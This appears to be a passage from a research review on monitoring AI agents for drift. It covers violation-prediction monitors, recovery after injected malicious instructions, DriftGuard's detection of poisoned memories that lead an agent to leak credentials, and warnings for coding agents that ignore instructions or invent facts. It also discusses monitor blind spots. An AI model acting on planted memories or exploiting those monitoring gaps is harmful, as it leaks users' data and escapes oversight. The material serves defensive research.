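Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to the elevated level and a 13% chance of a violation. An agent at the elevated level had a 7% chance of a violation at each step. An agent starting at the mild level therefore had about a 24% chance of a violation within two steps (0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07).

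These averages combine tasks with very different results. At the mild level, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85% for research and communication tasks, but below 5% for system administration and code debugging. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain for each of four categories.

One monitor was tested on Claude Sonnet as it carried out simulated office and technical tasks. The monitor detected 36 of 38 violations (95%), gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs (12%). A language model that judged each step separately detected 53% of violations and raised false alarms on 38% of safe runs.

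However, a much simpler rule would have done about as well. Of the 357 recorded runs, 186 ended in a violation, and 180 of those were in the communication and data-handling categories. Flagging every run in those two categories, without looking at any action, would have detected 97% of violations and flagged 12% of safe runs, compared with 95% and 12% for the monitor. Knowing the task clearly helps here, but the test doesn't show that tracking the agent's actions adds much.

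The labels are also rough because they depend on which tools the agent used. An email sent after reading customer data could count as a leak even if the agent had removed everything private. The training and test runs came from the same 40 written tasks, and no run lasted more than 25 steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from their model, in which a violation is the only permanent end state, so a run cannot end with the task safely finished.

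*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines normal behaviour separately for each task, starting from the set of all action sequences that would complete the task correctly. Two sequences count as equivalent if they differ only in the order of independent reads, or use different tools to reach the same final result. Drift begins at step d if the agent's actions matched some correct sequence before step d but match none from step d onward.

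Suppose an agent has to book a meeting. It can read the calendar and the contact list in either order without drifting. If it then starts deleting old invitations, its actions no longer match any correct sequence for the task. This would be drift even if the agent often deletes invitations in other tasks. But calling a rarely used tool is normal if the task requires it.

However, an operator seldom has a list of every correct sequence. El Hamraoui and colleagues used AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps that can check whether the agent reached the right result. They caused drift by inserting a malicious instruction into the agent's message history and tested recovery rather than detection. An outside detector has to supply the step where the drift is suspected to have started. A small language model then checks the steps backwards from there and decides whether to return to an earlier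 point or call a person.

In one test on 40 tasks, a GPT-4o agent completed 35.3% of its goals without drift and none with drift. The trained recovery model raised completion under drift to 27.5%. In those tasks, the agent made only harmless reads after the drift began. If the agent has already changed something, such as by sending money, the system calls a person, because undoing the message history would not reverse the change.

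### Memories that change actions or outcomes

To find out which memories mislead an agent, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, test each memory by running the rest of a task twice from the same starting point. One run uses the original memory, and the other uses a version from which a language model has removed anything suspicious. The comparison answers four questions:

- Did the next action change?
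- Did an attack that had succeeded now fail?
- Did a breach of the rules disappear?
- Did a task that had failed now succeed?

Only the last three concern outcomes. In an example from the paper, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories, one of which gives an attacker's address for payments. Another memory looks more suspicious but has no effect. Only cleaning the memory with the false address stops the agent from leaking the customer's credentials. A change in the agent's action alone would be weaker evidence, because the agent might choose a different tool and still book the right flight safely.

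Rerunning every task for every memory would take too long in live use, so Pan and colleagues run the comparisons beforehand, repeating each one three times and taking the majority result. They use the results to train a smaller model that predicts all four effects before the agent acts. DriftGuard flags a memory if any of the four predictions is high enough, so it can also flag one that changes an action without causing harm.

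The table compares its results with those of Claude Opus 5 on three collections of planted memories, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Claude Opus 5 received examples and ranked the same memories.

| Test collection | Harmful memories | DriftGuard AUC | Claude Opus 5 AUC | DriftGuard detections at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.94 | 0.80 | 67% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 73% |
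| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 55% |

A monitor with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when harmful memories are rare. In 1,000 memories from MPBench, about 41 would be harmful. At a 10% false-alarm rate, DriftGuard would flag about 23 of the harmful memories and 96 harmless ones, so about four out of five alarms would be false.

False alarms do less harm with DriftGuard than with many monitors, because it rewrites a flagged memory instead of blocking the agent. In the most severe test, it reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 3% and raised the task completion rate from 12% to 56%. In a separate timing test, it added about 1.5 seconds per task. But rewriting nearly every memory made agents much less successful at their tasks, so the threshold for flagging memories still matters.

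The tests show that DriftGuard can find memories planted by an attacker, but not whether it would catch an agent's own misleading lessons, such as the one drawn from the highly rated refund in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. It also examines one memory at a time, so it could miss harm that arises only when several memories combine.

### Conduct in long coding sessions

Coding agents sometimes forget a user's instructions during a long session or repeat a mistake the user has already pointed out. In *Nautilus Compass*, Wang (2026) tries to detect this with "anchors", short descriptions of good and bad conduct. An anchor for good conduct might describe opening a new website to check that it works, while one for bad conduct might describe assuming it works because the server is running.

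The system converts each message from the user into numbers and compares it with the anchors:

score = average similarity to the 3 closest good anchors − average similarity to the 3 closest bad anchors.

Some anchors can count more than others in the averages. If the score falls below −0.032, or the message is very similar to any one bad anchor, the system adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

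The score depends only on what the user writes, so two agents that receive the same message get the same score, even if one follows the user's rules and the other ignores them. The system can detect situations where mistakes are likely, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

The AUC was 0.83 on messages from real Claude Code sessions, which a language model had labelled, and 0.92 on 100 invented messages. Wang had used the invented messages to compare designs and set thresholds, so the second figure is probably too optimistic. The wording of the anchors mattered most. Replacing general maxims with sentences about concrete actions raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79.

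Better detection led to only a modest improvement in behaviour. Wang gave the warnings to six language models and used a seventh to judge the results. The models became significantly better at not inventing facts or past agreements, but did not improve significantly on the other three kinds of behaviour. They got slightly worse at refusing destructive requests, though this could be chance. Wang suggests that the warning may have put the bad behaviour into words for the model. The one positive result is fairly weak, because four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

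Nautilus Compass can adjust the weights of its anchors over time. When a user reports a false alarm, the system multiplies the weight of the anchor responsible by 0.7, and for each correct alarm it multiplies the weight by 1.1. It accepts the new weights only if they improve results on a fixed test. This resembles a guarded baseline, but Wang has not tested it with users over a long period.

### How old the references were

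The monitors' references for normal behaviour differ greatly, and few were old enough for ageing to matter.

| Test | Source of the drift | Reference for normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Deliberate alterations, then unexplained differences on live endpoints | Published weights, compared once |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | Deliberate alterations, then suspected changes on live endpoints | The previous day's answers |
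| Chauvin and colleagues, B3IT | Deliberate alterations, then changes on live endpoints | Answers up to 23 days old |
| Bridgeford and Helm | Simulations, then natural changes in politicians' posts | The same agents about six months earlier |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | Hand-written tasks in a simulated environment | Other runs of the same tasks |
| El Hamraoui and colleagues | Malicious instructions inserted by the researchers | Correct ways to complete each task |
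| Pan and colleagues | Planted memories | A second run with one memory cleaned |
| Wang | Invented messages and real coding sessions | Hand-written anchors |

B3IT comes closest to testing an ageing baseline in live use, but its 23-day test was shorter than the 30-day half-life in NIDES. The study of politicians covers almost seven years, but its main test compares only neighbouring dates. None of these tests let old behaviour fade from a record of an agent's tool calls and then checked what the monitor missed. The simulations by Rath and Fernandez used baselines of agents' past behaviour, but those agents were not in real use.

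Some references avoid the problem of fading altogether. A list of correct ways to book a meeting stays accurate until the company changes its booking rules, even if the agent hasn't booked one for a year. The operator has to update the list when the rules change, regardless of how often the task occurs.

### What security teams report

Many companies say they already monitor their agents' behaviour. In November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells security software based on behavioural monitoring, published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. About half said their organisations kept baselines for AI agents. Nearly half called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining such baselines, while about two in five called them very or extremely effective.

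So few answers in between suggest that respondents' situations differ sharply. One possible reason is that many who answered "not at all" have no baseline for agents, but the published figures don't show how the two answers overlap. According to IT Brew, 87% also said their organisations had behavioural baselining in general mostly or comprehensively in operation. Much of this confidence may come from baselines for people's sign-ins, which 76% of organisations had.

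Despite the doubts about agents, about 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. These identities include AI agents, service accounts and connections between applications. Yet only about half of organisations kept baselines for each of these three groups, fewer than kept them for people's sign-ins.

Respondents may have been thinking mainly of simple accounts, such as one that runs the same backup every night, which is easier to monitor than a person. An agent that chooses its own steps may be harder to monitor. The survey doesn't test this explanation, and it measures opinions rather than detection or false-alarm rates. Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in showing that companies need better monitoring.

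Respondents most often named false alarms and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines. One security leader in healthcare described authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A monitor that treats their return as suspicious will flag people doing their jobs, and it would also flag an agent for producing a yearly report.

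Just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly of any kind. An agent that existed for 30 seconds would no longer exist by then, so investigators would depend on the company's records of its assignment and permissions.

Some companies don't know which agents they have. Patricia Titus, Abnormal AI's field chief information security officer, told IT Brew that many companies had deployed agents before they had security controls. She advises them to list their agents and give each one an owner, who would then define its normal behaviour.
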